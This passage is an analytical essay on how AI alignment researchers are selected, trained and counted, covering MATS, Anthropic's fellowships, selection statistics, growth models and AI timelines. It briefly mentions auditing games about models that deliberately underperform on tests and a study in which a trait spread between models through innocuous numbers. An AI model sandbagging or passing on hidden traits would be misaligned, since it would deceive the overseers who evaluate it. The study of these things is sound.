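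An auditing game could also serve as the performance test for a course. The organisers would choose twice as many suitable applicants as they had places, admit half by lottery, and ask everyone to audit the same unfamiliar models after the course. If untrained people found 40% of the flaws and trained people found 60%, and each person audited one model, the organisers would need about 97 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. ARENA's courses are much smaller than that, so ARENA would have to combine several courses or give each person several models. Either option would cost less than most medical trials and be more informative than participants' ratings of the course or mentors' ratings of fellows.

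### Running experiments and choosing directions

Alignment research probably has the same fractionated expertise as accounting, so a good auditor is not necessarily a good judge of which research is worth doing. Writing code, building a fair comparison and noticing that a surprising result comes from a bug all give feedback within hours or days, and a student can practise them hundreds of times. Someone who picks a research direction may wait three years to see whether it leads anywhere. They might make ten such choices in a career, and each outcome will also depend on luck, colleagues and what new models can do by then.

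Even small choices of this kind seem to be difficult. In 2025 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed experts in language processing pairs of research ideas and asked which idea in each pair would do better on standard benchmarks. The experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A language model trained for the task was right 64.4% of the time. The pairs came from published papers, so the experts did not have to rule out the hopeless ideas that supervisors regularly reject, and they may be better at that. Still, the result is a reason for caution when a senior researcher is confident that a student's project will fail.

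Researchers can create some of the missing feedback themselves. Before each experiment, a newcomer and a mentor could write down the result they expect and how confident they are, then compare notes a week later. After fifty experiments, they would know whether the mentor's predictions were better, and on which kinds of question. Learning which experiments had been worth running would take much longer.

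## How alignment researchers are selected and trained

Mentored fellowships are the most common way for outsiders to get a research job in AI safety, according to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026). They offer the longer research practice that courses lack. The largest programme, MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), runs in Berkeley and London. Its summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*). The mentors came from organisations such as Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control.

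### The main routes

Anthropic runs a fellowship, and the research centre Constellation runs one called Astra in Berkeley. SPAR (Supervised Program for Alignment Research) is online and part time, so people can do it alongside a job. Other newcomers take a doctorate or apply directly for a research post.

| Route | Length | Pay | Who enters | Contact with a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks, then 6–12 months for most fellows | $15,000, plus housing and meals | Mostly people with some research experience | At least an hour a week |
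| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | Strong programmers, with or without a doctorate | Joint work on a project that the mentor proposed |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | People moving into AI safety full time | Placement with a researcher, in person |
| SPAR | About 3 months, part time | None | Students and people with other jobs | Online, usually in a small team |
| Doctoral study | 3–6 years | A student stipend | Graduates whom a professor agrees to supervise | Regular meetings for years |
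| Direct hiring | Permanent | A full salary | People with a record in research or engineering | Daily work with colleagues |

Anthropic's weekly stipend in mid-2026 was about three times MATS's, not counting MATS's free housing. For winter 2027, MATS raised its stipend to $19,200 and each fellow's computing budget from $12,000 to $24,000. Anthropic first planned its programme as a pilot with 10–15 fellows, but says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025.

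Mikhail, who published a guide to these programmes on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, recommends taking them in order of difficulty. A beginner would start with BlueDot's short courses, learn the engineering from ARENA, and do one or more part-time fellowships before applying to MATS or Astra. SPAR accepts roughly 20% of applicants, though its most popular project in autumn 2025 got 249 applications, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*. MATS accepts about 5%, and Larkin cites an estimate of 1.6% for Anthropic's programme.

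Mikhail's anecdotal impression is that the median person accepted to a full-time fellowship already has a first-author paper at a leading machine-learning conference, or something equivalent. If this is right, these programmes mostly redirect people who learned to do research elsewhere. Mikhail advises machine-learning researchers with several publications to apply only to the top fellowships or go straight for a job.

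A doctorate gives a student much more time than a fellowship does to choose a question, get it wrong and try another. But it requires a professor who can supervise alignment research, and few departments have one. Some people combine the two routes. In a 2024 survey of MATS alumni, one had returned to a doctorate at Imperial College London with an idea from the fellowship, and another was about to pause a doctorate to join Anthropic.

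A MATS fellow who meets a mentor for an hour a week gets only twelve hours of mentoring over the summer. Some mentors give more. At the Alignment Research Center, a small group that works on the theory of neural networks, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. Fellows also share an office and learn from each other. In the 2024 survey, 72% of alumni called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. The mentors who helped least were generally short of time or new to mentoring.

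### One application to MATS

Suppose a doctoral student who studies how image-recognition systems fail applies to MATS for summer 2026. She fills in a general application by 18 January, which takes an hour or two. MATS forbids applicants to write any of it with a language model unless a form or test explicitly allows it. A language model does the first screening of applications.

MATS (2026), a working analysis dated 10 May with no named author, describes what happens next. It uses applicants' records and mentors' ratings that only the programme would hold. MATS's public pages describe a similar sequence of stages but omit the scoring formula.

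For empirical research, meaning experiments on real models, a language model scores each applicant's research, technical and soft skills. The technical score is a weighted average of machine learning (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS also multiplies the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to their chosen research groups, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant.

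Suppose the student gets 8 out of 10 for research in an adjacent area, 7 for machine learning, 6 for software, 5 for mathematics and 6 for soft skills:

- Research: 8 × 0.85 = 6.8
- Technical: 0.50 × 7 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.20 × 5 = 6.3
- Total: 0.50 × 6.8 + 0.35 × 6.3 + 0.15 × 6 = 6.505

She would have scored 7.105 if her research had been directly relevant. Even a perfect 10 for machine learning would have added only 0.525, not enough to make up the difference. A physicist with the same marks and distant experience would have scored 5.505. MATS says it welcomes people who are missed by traditional routes, but its formula makes it hard for a good researcher from another field to get through.

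About 2,200 people applied to MATS, and the 600 or so with the highest scores reached the last stage. In that stage they applied to "streams", each led by one or more mentors with a shared research agenda. Mentors interviewed applicants or set them test tasks, then ranked them. MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list.

If the student gets an offer in the spring, she starts in June. In the stream that Anthropic helps to run, dozens of researchers first pitch projects. Fellows spend about a week trying some out, and from the second week they work on one with the researcher who proposed it. A research manager employed by MATS helps when a project stalls. MATS (2026) tells applicants about two milestones, a research plan and a poster that fellows present at a closing symposium.

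She can then apply to stay for another 6–12 months. MATS decides based on her mentor's endorsement and reviews of her work by people who do not know whose it is. About three-quarters of fellows continue, and MATS estimates that the extension makes up about 60% of the total time fellows spend on the programme. Fellows therefore get most of their practice after the first twelve weeks, when they work much more independently.

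Real fellows have taken less direct paths to jobs. According to his profile, reproduced on Longterm Wiki, Thomas Larsen took part in summer 2022 and again the following winter, under different mentors. He wrote an overview of approaches to AI safety, continued that work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group. He now works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Another former fellow, Joseph Bloom, stayed in technical research. According to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he heads a team at the UK's AI Security Institute that published the auditing game about models that deliberately do badly on tests.

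### How much luck there is in selection

yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, records applying to seven programmes, which took about 61 hours in all. MATS alone took 22. This applicant got a perfect 600 on MATS's coding test and completed a mentor's test task, but MATS made no offer. Astra, SPAR and ERA, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, all did. SPAR's offer came only after a mix-up, because two mentors who wanted yeedrag on their projects discovered that the programme had sent a rejection.

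One person's results prove little, but MATS's data also suggest that applications predict fellows' performance poorly. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares information from applications, such as test scores and education, with mentors' later ratings.

| Cohort | Fellows in the analysis | Variation in ratings that application data explained |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 57 | 8% |
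| 8 | 67 | 34% |
| 9 | 55 | 26% |

The analysis sums this up as "at most ~25%", but its own table gives higher figures for two of the three cohorts. The table probably overstates how well applications predict ratings, because with so few people a statistical model will find patterns in pure chance. For the last two cohorts the model used at least seven measures, and seven columns of random numbers would on average explain about 11% of the variation among 67 people and 13% among 55. A standard correction for this reduces the three figures to about 2%, 26% and 15%, or less.

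Other summaries in the analysis need similar care, and the tables are more useful than the text around them. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* states that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree has grown, but its table shows a fall from 44% to 35%.

### The coding test

The analysis found that applicants with higher coding test scores were more likely to get in. In the three cohorts studied, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a better score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. But among those who got in, the score had almost no relation to mentors' ratings. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

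Judging a selection test only by the people who were admitted is risky, because most of those who would have done badly are missing. Suppose good research depends equally on coding and on choosing good questions, each scored from 1 to 10, with all scores equally common and the two skills unrelated. Among all applicants, those with 10 for coding have a total 2 points higher, on average, than those with 8. Now suppose a programme admits only people with a total of 18 or more. Anyone admitted with 8 for coding must have 10 for questions, while people with 10 for coding can get in with 8, 9 or 10 for questions. The average gap between the two groups falls from 2 points to 1, and a gap that small might go unnoticed in a cohort of 60 with imprecise ratings.

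This seems to happen at MATS. yeedrag knew of people who got in with 480 or 500 on the coding test, below the average applicant's 540, and their applications were presumably strong in other ways. The programme's overall score loses accuracy in a similar way. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that when an applicant ranked by a mentor was randomly paired with an unranked one, the ranked applicant had the higher score 82% of the time in the whole pool but 68% of the time among finalists. The 82% is partly circular, since mentors could hardly rank people already excluded for low scores.

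One result supports using the coding test. MATS let 14 applicants with low overall scores through to the last stage because they had done well on the test. Mentors ranked 5 of them, but none of the 14 lowest scorers who had got through in the normal way. MATS therefore has good reason to ignore small differences between strong coders, but not to stop checking whether applicants can code. To find out how useful the test is, MATS would have to admit some people with low scores on it without requiring them to be stronger in other areas, and see how they did.

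A longer trial may be the best alternative. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, invited about 32 people to a five-week online programme in February 2026 and planned to choose some of them for the summer, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). Astra uses a shorter version, in which applicants get a research topic and five hours to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a presentation. Both exercises resemble the job more than a coding test does, though five weeks is a lot to ask of someone who may not get a place.

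### What mentors' ratings measure

The mentors' ratings are also an uncertain guide. Mentors score fellows on knowledge of their research area, carrying out research, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the programme's mission. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single underlying factor accounted for 60–69% of the variation in four cohorts' scores, so fellows who scored high on one quality usually scored high on the rest. These qualities should be fairly separate, since a careful experimenter may know little about AI safety.

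The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a general impression affects every judgement. A mentor who enjoys working with a fellow may overrate both the fellow's experiments and the fellow's commitment. Alternatively, good fellows may really be good at most things, perhaps because people who care about the mission study harder. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because the same mentor gave all four.

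Outside reviewers could help, and MATS already uses them to assess fellows' written research plans. Their marks agreed only weakly with the mentors' ratings, and the agreement was weaker in later cohorts. The reviewers may have judged the writing while the mentors judged the person, or one group may have been less accurate. Either way, a course that used mentors' ratings as its performance test could reward fellows for making a good impression.

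Mentors sometimes make testable predictions about fellows. According to MATS, after the winter 2023–24 programme mentors thought that 77% of the fellows they evaluated could publish a paper at a top conference and that 41% could get a job offer from an AI safety team within a year. Comparing each prediction with what the fellow went on to do would show whether mentors can recognise promising researchers.

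### Where fellows go afterwards

MATS reports that 75% of people who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, an outside study of 647 LinkedIn profiles from nine fellowships, gives a figure of roughly 80%. But the study found profiles for only 218 MATS fellows at a time when the programme counted 446. People who have left AI safety may be less likely to list an old fellowship, which could make the 80% figure too high.

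The 2024 survey has a similar problem, because only 46% of alumni replied. Of the 72 who did, 49% were working or interning on alignment and 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%. Depending on what those who didn't reply were doing, the true share of all alumni could have been anywhere from 36% to 90%.

MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies, mostly from recent cohorts. Alumni chose whether to respond, and successful ones were probably more willing to. The employer figures are also hard to believe. MATS reports that 94% of respondents in one cohort work at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI developers, so the categories must overlap or someone has miscoded them.

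The survey is more interesting on how the fellowship helped. Respondents could name several benefits:

| What alumni credited | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |

More people named skill than any other benefit. The analysis's conclusion that connections and credentials "dominate the list" is defensible only if the résumé, the connections and the reference count as one category, with 75 mentions between them. MATS seems to teach something, but part of what fellows gain also seems to be proof to employers that they were good enough to get in. That proof is valuable in a field that relies on personal reputation, and its value doesn't depend on what a fellow learned during the twelve weeks.

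Publications raise the same question. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication possibly or probably would not have happened without MATS, but only 8% said the programme had made the publication much better. One respondent thought staying in a machine-learning engineering job would have improved their engineering skills more. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* found that in the two latest cohorts with data, the publication record in a fellow's application was the clearest predictor of whether they would publish.

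### A fair comparison with rejected applicants

To measure what its training adds, MATS would need to know what its fellows would have done without it. Ordinary rejected applicants are a poor comparison because mentors thought they were weaker. As with courses, a fair trial would choose among equally promising applicants by lottery and have everyone, admitted or not, do the same audit of unfamiliar models. MATS would also have to follow nearly everyone in both groups for two or three years, including people who leave the field, and record what other training each person got.

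The summer 2026 cohort was large enough to start a randomised trial. MATS could have given 60 places to the mentors' clear favourites and filled the other 60 by lottery from the next 120 applicants. Detecting a 20-percentage-point difference in the audit takes nearly 100 people in each group, so two such cohorts would be enough.

Some of the losers would go to Astra or another fellowship. If a third of them did, and it helped them just as much, the gap would shrink from 20 percentage points to about 13, and the trial would need more than twice as many people. The trial would then measure what MATS adds beyond the other programmes, which would help a funder choose between them but would not show whether fellowships work in general.

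Comparing MATS applicants who just reached the last stage with those who just missed it would not help measure the fellowship's effect. The cut-off between them is sharp, but mentors hardly ever ranked the lowest scorers who got through, so almost nobody near it became a fellow.

Mentors might dislike leaving places to chance, but selection would probably suffer little, because the analysis itself describes fine ranking among the best applicants as "largely guesswork". A lottery would also not reduce the number of people trained. The main difficulty would be keeping in touch with those who lost. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* suggests that programmes share a database of near-miss applicants to direct them to other opportunities. With the applicants' consent, researchers could also use it to follow them.

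### Senior people from other fields

A physics professor would score lower under the MATS formula for distant experience. Anthropic has started to look for such people through the Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks, three months or six months that took applications until 22 November 2026. It wants professors in quantitative subjects, technical founders and senior engineers who intend to move into AI safety full time. Applicants need no background in machine learning.

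| | Anthropic Fellows | Anthropic Residency |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 6 weeks to 6 months |
| Pay, as a yearly rate | About $200,000 | $350,000–$500,000 |
| Main requirement | Strong programming | A record of leading ambitious technical work |
| Help with machine learning | Learned mainly through the project | Time for private study, talks and guidance |
| Mentor | An Anthropic researcher | An Anthropic researcher, with regular individual meetings |

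Anthropic argues that as models improve, the ability to frame a research agenda and "judge what is worth doing" increasingly matters most. It says senior people in quantitative fields often have this ability already, so they mainly need to learn about current AI. The reasoning is plausible, because a resident can now ask a model to write the code for an experiment but still has to decide which experiment to run.

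It is less certain whether research judgement transfers between fields. A physicist learns which questions are promising from decades of results in physics, and research on expertise suggests that such intuition may not work in other fields. Anthropic points out that many of its senior researchers began as physicists, mathematicians or neuroscientists. But they may have spent years in machine learning before their judgement became good, and looking only at current staff leaves out scientists who changed fields and did badly.

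The Residency resembles Wundt's move into philosophy and Manne's retraining of law professors. Six weeks is long enough for a mathematician to find out whether they like the work, but probably too short to test anyone's judgement about research, since few projects would have produced results by then. Anthropic could learn more about residents' judgement by comparing their predictions of experimental results with its own staff's.

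Judgement also features in another post that Anthropic advertised in autumn 2026, the *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, which offers philosophers, economists, lawyers and other experts $100,000–$167,000 for four months. These fellows mainly test and improve how well Anthropic's model Claude reasons in their own fields, so most would not be training as alignment researchers.

MATS also has a residency for people who already have a research agenda. Larkin lists a term of 6–24 months, pay of $155,000–$285,000 a year, and up to 30 residents a year. Residents have advisers but work largely on their own, so the programme fills part of the gap between a short fellowship and a permanent post.

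### Which topics the programmes favour

Most fellows run experiments on language models. Mikhail estimates that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, and most fellowship teams do too. Anthropic lists among its fellows' research areas scalable oversight, control, interpretability, security, model welfare and "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehavior.

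One of its fellows' projects is an example of work that suits a placement of this length, because a small team could do it in months with existing models and the result was easy to recognise. The fellows gave one model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model on the numbers, and it developed the same preference, although the numbers had no apparent connection with owls. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. A harmful trait could spread in the same way, even after developers had carefully filtered the data.

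Some fellows at Anthropic work less directly on safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026) lists separate tracks for reinforcement learning and for the performance of machine-learning systems. Work in either could be as useful for building stronger models as for aligning them.

At MATS, the choice of topics depends mostly on the choice of mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to be mentors and asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS had room for only about 80 fellows. Twelve advisers from research groups, AI developers, policy institutes and funders rated the mentor applicants. MATS generally accepted those with an average rating of at least 7 out of 10, and took some rated between 5 and 7 to keep a range of topics. It calls this system a "chain of trust", in which advisers select mentors, mentors select fellows, and fellows often select projects.

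Because of the advisers' ratings, MATS accepted mentors in interpretability at a lower rate than mentors in evaluations, oversight and control. Relying on advisers is sensible when staff cannot be experts in everything. But it means that a mentor with an unpopular idea has to impress people who are already influential in the field. The places for lower-rated mentors are the main protection against every cohort learning the same few approaches.

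The streams also look for different skills. In the 2026 data, interpretability mentors favoured applicants who were strong in mathematics and research, while mentors in control and oversight put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. An applicant who seems average overall may therefore suit one stream very well.

Theory has a smaller place. The summer 2026 programme included the Alignment Research Center and a stream on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason and when people could justifiably trust one. The agent foundations mentor, Abram Demski, looks for people who combine philosophy with mathematics and settles on a topic with each fellow by about the second week. The fellow then has ten weeks to produce something for the final poster, which is much harder with a theorem than with an experiment. The extension gives fellows more time, but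 they have to qualify for it with the work they finish in the summer.

MATS has also recently added tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations (*Autumn 2026*). In one biosecurity stream, fellows study physical defences against engineered germs, such as shelters and stockpiles of protective equipment. This work may well reduce harm from AI, but a fellow who spends ten weeks on it will not learn how to align a model. The total number of MATS fellows therefore overstates how many alignment researchers it trains.

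## How fast the number of alignment researchers can grow

In 2025 about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, which includes alignment and related work such as preventing users from bypassing a chatbot's safeguards. That number can grow only as fast as experienced researchers train newcomers and employers recruit people from other fields. It is unclear how long the training will stay useful, because some forecasters expect AI to do AI research better than any human by the end of 2027.

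### How many there are

The figure of 600 comes from a list of 70 organisations, 67 of them active. Its compiler looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then guessed how many people at each organisation worked full time on technical safety. A similar list of 49 organisations gave about 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, also puts the total for 2025 at over a thousand.

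The lists probably miss many people, such as staff at AI developers who work on safety only some of the time. The compiler put Google DeepMind's team at 30, but one reader thought it had more than 40. One organisation, however, appeared twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other, which inflated the count. *What do I mean by AI Safety?* quotes a much higher estimate, that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks from very capable AI. That estimate presumably uses a looser definition.

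Estimates of past growth differ even more. 80,000 Hours describes growth of 3000% in eight years from a few dozen people in 2017, or about 54% a year. The technical list implies only 21% a year since 2010. Part of the gap arises because the compiler gave each organisation its 2025 size for every year since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, is counted as having 30 safety researchers in 2010, which makes the early field look too big and its growth too slow. An earlier count by the same person found about 300 technical researchers in 2022. The 2025 list has twice as many, which means growth of 26% a year, though it also includes organisations that the earlier count missed.

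There seems to be no comparable count for 2026. The number of alignment researchers in the narrower sense is smaller than any of these figures, probably several hundred.

### A model of growth through mentoring

A simple formula shows what growth depends on. Next year's number of researchers equals this year's number times (1 − a + m·k·p), where:

- a is the share of researchers who leave each year
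- m is the share who mentor newcomers
- k is the number of newcomers per mentor each year
- p is the share of newcomers who stay in the field.

In a hypothetical field of 600 researchers, 60 leave over the year (a = 0.1) and another 60 act as mentors (m = 0.1). The mentors train an average of 2.4 newcomers each (k = 2.4), or 144 in total, of whom about 115 stay (p = 0.8). The field ends the year with 655 people, a rise of 9.2%.

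| Share who mentor | Growth per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.4% | Never |
| 10% | 9.2% | 7.9 |
| 16% | 20.7% | 3.7 |
| 30% | 47.6% | 1.8 |

With these values, about one researcher in nineteen has to mentor just to replace the people who leave. The 21% growth rate from the technical list would be consistent with about one in six mentoring.

Two of the four values are assumptions. Nobody seems to have measured a, the share of alignment researchers who leave each year, and the growth rate depends heavily on it. If a were 0.2, a field in which 10% mentor would shrink slightly. The share who mentor is also unknown, so the table gives a range.

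The other two values, k and p, come from MATS. It had 1.2 fellows per mentor in summer 2026, and k = 2.4 assumes that each mentor takes that many twice a year. The value of p is based on MATS's statement that about 80% of its alumni work in AI safety or security. But MATS is very selective, and some of those alumni work on policy or run organisations. If only half of newcomers stayed, a field in which 10% of researchers mentor would grow by 2% a year and take 35 years to double.

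For fellowships in general, 80% is probably too high. An estimate from spring 2026 is that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships that year. If 80% of them stayed in the field, they would outnumber everyone on both 2025 lists. The lists may be far too short, and some people do two or three fellowships and are counted each time. But many fellows, especially in part-time and online programmes, probably do not get a job in the field.

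### Newcomers who cannot mentor yet

The formula also assumes that the share of researchers who mentor stays the same as the field grows, but a new researcher may need several years to become a useful mentor. If 180 of the 600 researchers mentor at the start, a tenth of those mentors leave each year, and no newcomer is ready to replace them for three years, about 131 of the original mentors will remain at the end of that period.

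| Year | Researchers if 30% always mentor | Researchers if newcomers do not mentor | Share who mentor in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 600 | 600 | 30% |
| 1 | 886 | 886 | 18% |
| 2 | 1,307 | 1,108 | 13% |
| 3 | 1,929 | 1,277 | 10% |

Growth in the first year is the same in both cases, but by the third year the field without new mentors is growing by 15% instead of 48%. One or two years of very fast growth are therefore weak evidence that fast growth will continue. A programme that helps people become mentors a year earlier may increase the size of the field in 2030 more than one that adds places for beginners.

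### Whether mentors are the main limit

In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about what kinds of people they needed. Technical organisations complained most about a lack of senior people to supervise juniors. Even those with money to hire felt they could take only people who needed little supervision, and they relied heavily on references from researchers they trusted. A newcomer therefore needs an experienced researcher's time during both the fellowship and the first job, but the formula counts only the fellowship.

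MATS Research presents these claims as impressions from interviews, and some other facts fit them less well. In winter 2024–25, would-be mentors asked MATS for nearly three times as many fellows as it had room for. Several other fellowships reject the great majority of applicants yet leave places unfilled. Some large organisations told MATS Research that they had senior staff with time to supervise more people but could not get approval for the posts. The field seems to lack good mentors who can offer a permanent job afterwards more than it lacks people willing to mentor.

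Research managers could take over some of the mentors' work. A manager doesn't have to be an outstanding researcher to keep a project on schedule and notice when a fellow is stuck, and the mentor can then focus on deciding which experiment to run.

### Hiring from other fields

Employers can also recruit people who are already good researchers or engineers, which is faster than training beginners. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, presumably by hiring people whom universities and other companies had trained.

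The model can include direct hires as h, the number hired each year as a share of the field. The multiplier then becomes 1 − a + m·k·p + h. The table uses an assumed value of h = 0.1, which is 60 hires a year for a field of 600.

| Share who mentor | Growth without direct hires | Growth with direct hires | Years to double with direct hires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.2% | 19.2% | 3.9 |
| 30% | 47.6% | 57.6% | 1.5 |

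Direct hiring makes the most difference when few people mentor, in which case it halves the doubling time. It helps even more if the recruits can soon mentor. If 30 of the 60 recruits could mentor after a year, they would train 72 newcomers the following year, and about 58 would stay, almost as many as the original hires. Whether recruits can mentor that soon depends on how well research judgement transfers between fields, which Anthropic's Residency may help to show. Larkin lists another new programme, M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals.

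Direct hiring also exposes a weakness in p, which counts everyone who stays, including those who would have entered the field anyway. Raising the share who mentor from 10% to 30% appears to add 38.4 percentage points to yearly growth. If employers would have hired half of the extra people without a fellowship, the true gain is 19.2 points. Ryan Kidd of MATS has written that the programme emphasises "acceleration over conversion", meaning it mostly speeds up people who are already heading for the field. Kidd's reasons are that researchers take a long time to produce, many drop out and mentors are scarce. This is a sensible use of good mentors, but it makes the 80% a poor measure of how many researchers MATS adds.

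### Fewer computer science students

The supply of applicants may also be changing. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) cites National Student Clearinghouse data showing that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American universities fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026. Over two years, enrolment fell by 18% in undergraduate programmes and 27% in graduate programmes.

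Fellowships will not run out of applicants. MATS had about 18 applicants per place in summer 2026, and would still have had 13 if applications had dropped by 27%. The quality of the best applicants is a bigger concern. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even as the selection process changed. MATS concludes that the applicant pool limits quality more than selection does.

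Journalists link the fall in enrolment to the loss of entry-level coding jobs, so it may mainly put off people who wanted an ordinary programming career rather than those who would have become researchers. Some strong programmers who cannot find such a job may apply to fellowships instead. The fall in graduate enrolment will probably matter sooner, since new undergraduates are still several years from doing research.

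### What AI does to juniors and their mentors

Many newcomers have started by running experiments other people designed. AI agents now do much of this work. Some teams at leading developers told MATS Research that their processes had "completely changed" in three years, and that they were moving towards agents that build whole features on their own. Experienced engineers got more from these tools than juniors did because they noticed badly designed code, which juniors often accepted and somebody later had to rewrite.

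The organisations expected to need fewer junior staff for technical execution within two to five years. When interviewed, they still mostly wanted what MATS Research calls "Iterators", people who quickly run experiments on an established research agenda. Most of the technical organisations expected "Connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years. These predictions may be wrong, and MATS Research has not formally checked how accurate its similar report from 2024 was.

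If they are right, it will be difficult to teach new researchers which experiments are worth running, because researchers have traditionally learned this by running many themselves. A fellow who gives that work to an agent may finish more projects and learn less from each. But a fellow who gets a result in a day instead of a month also finds out much sooner that an idea was bad. Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the fellow has to predict and explain the results or only hand them in.

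AI agents could also either free up mentors' time or lead some mentors to stop mentoring. A fellow can ask a model why the code crashes and save the weekly meeting for questions about the research. If that let each mentor take 3.6 newcomers a year instead of 2.4, a field in which 10% mentor would grow by 18.8% a year and double in about four years. But senior researchers could also use agents instead of mentoring, because an agent can start an experiment right away, while a fellow may need months of help before being useful. If this led half of the mentors to stop, the share of the field who mentor would fall from 10% to 5% and the field would shrink.

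A researcher who stops mentoring might be making a reasonable choice, since mentoring takes up their own time but benefits the whole field. Funders could encourage mentoring by paying for mentors' time or by requiring grant recipients to supervise.

### When AI might match the best researchers

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) set out the AI Futures Project's new forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November. They all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

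Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an assessment by the evaluation group METR, which estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that the use of AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Extrapolating recent trends in several ways gives dates from 2027 to mid-2028.

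Less than three months earlier, the group had put the chance of an effect this large by November at less than 4%, even using its most aggressive model. It was reasonable to change the forecast after such a surprise, but the group has not worked out why its model was wrong, and a forecast that has just changed this much could change again.

Other forecasts are later. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo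 of the AI Futures Project puts that chance above 50%.

The main disagreement is whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed supply of computer chips and real-world data. If it can, better AI would find more efficient methods, which would produce even better AI, and years of progress could happen in months. Erdil thinks the evidence does not justify much confidence in this.

The forecasts are for different events. Full automation includes work unrelated to AI research, so Erdil could consistently expect AI to match the best AI researchers well before 2040. For someone planning a training programme, 2040 is therefore close to the latest date these forecasts suggest.

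### What pays off under each date

Training is worth the time only if people can use it before AI does the work better. The table shows how many years a trained person could work before each date if a funder or newcomer makes a decision in January 2027.

| Investment | Training ends | Before the end of 2027 | Before the end of 2030 | Before the end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month placement for a senior scientist | Mid-2027 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 13.5 |
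| Fellowship with an extension | Around mid-2028 | 0 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| New one-year master's degree | Early 2029 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Doctorate starting in autumn 2027 | 2030–2033 | 0 | Almost none | 7–10 |
| First doctorates from a new department | 2035–2038 | 0 | 0 | 3–6 |

The master's degree in this table takes just over two years from the founding of the institute to the end of the first course, as the Australian National University's did. Its graduates would probably still need a fellowship. The new department takes five years to hire its professors, as Boston University's expansion in biomedical engineering did, and admits students only after that.

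A whole discipline usually takes longer. Eight technology fields that became established took a median of 18 years to do so from the first deliberate work. Genetic circuits took 5 years, and meat grown from cells took 63, counting from one man's efforts in the 1950s. The median leaves out fields that never became established, so a founder should expect worse. Alignment isn't starting from nothing, since it has had researchers since the early 2000s, but a plan to build departments first makes sense only if something like Erdil's forecast is right.

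If the AI Futures Project is right, almost no new training will finish in time. It would then be best to support people who can already do the work, by moving experienced engineers on to urgent problems, paying for their computing, and perhaps asking some mentors to spend 2027 on their own research. Suppose that training one newcomer takes ten weeks of a mentor's time, or a fifth of a working year, and that the newcomer then gets half as much done as the mentor. If newcomers have an 80% chance of staying, one who finishes in mid-2028 will on average have made up for the mentor's lost work by the end of that year, and will have done five times that amount by the end of 2030. If AI takes over in 2027, the mentor's ten weeks will be mostly wasted.

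The table understates the value of long training, because fellows and doctoral students do research while they learn. A doctoral student could publish a useful result in the second year. A funder could shorten the wait further by paying students halfway through a machine learning doctorate to switch to alignment.

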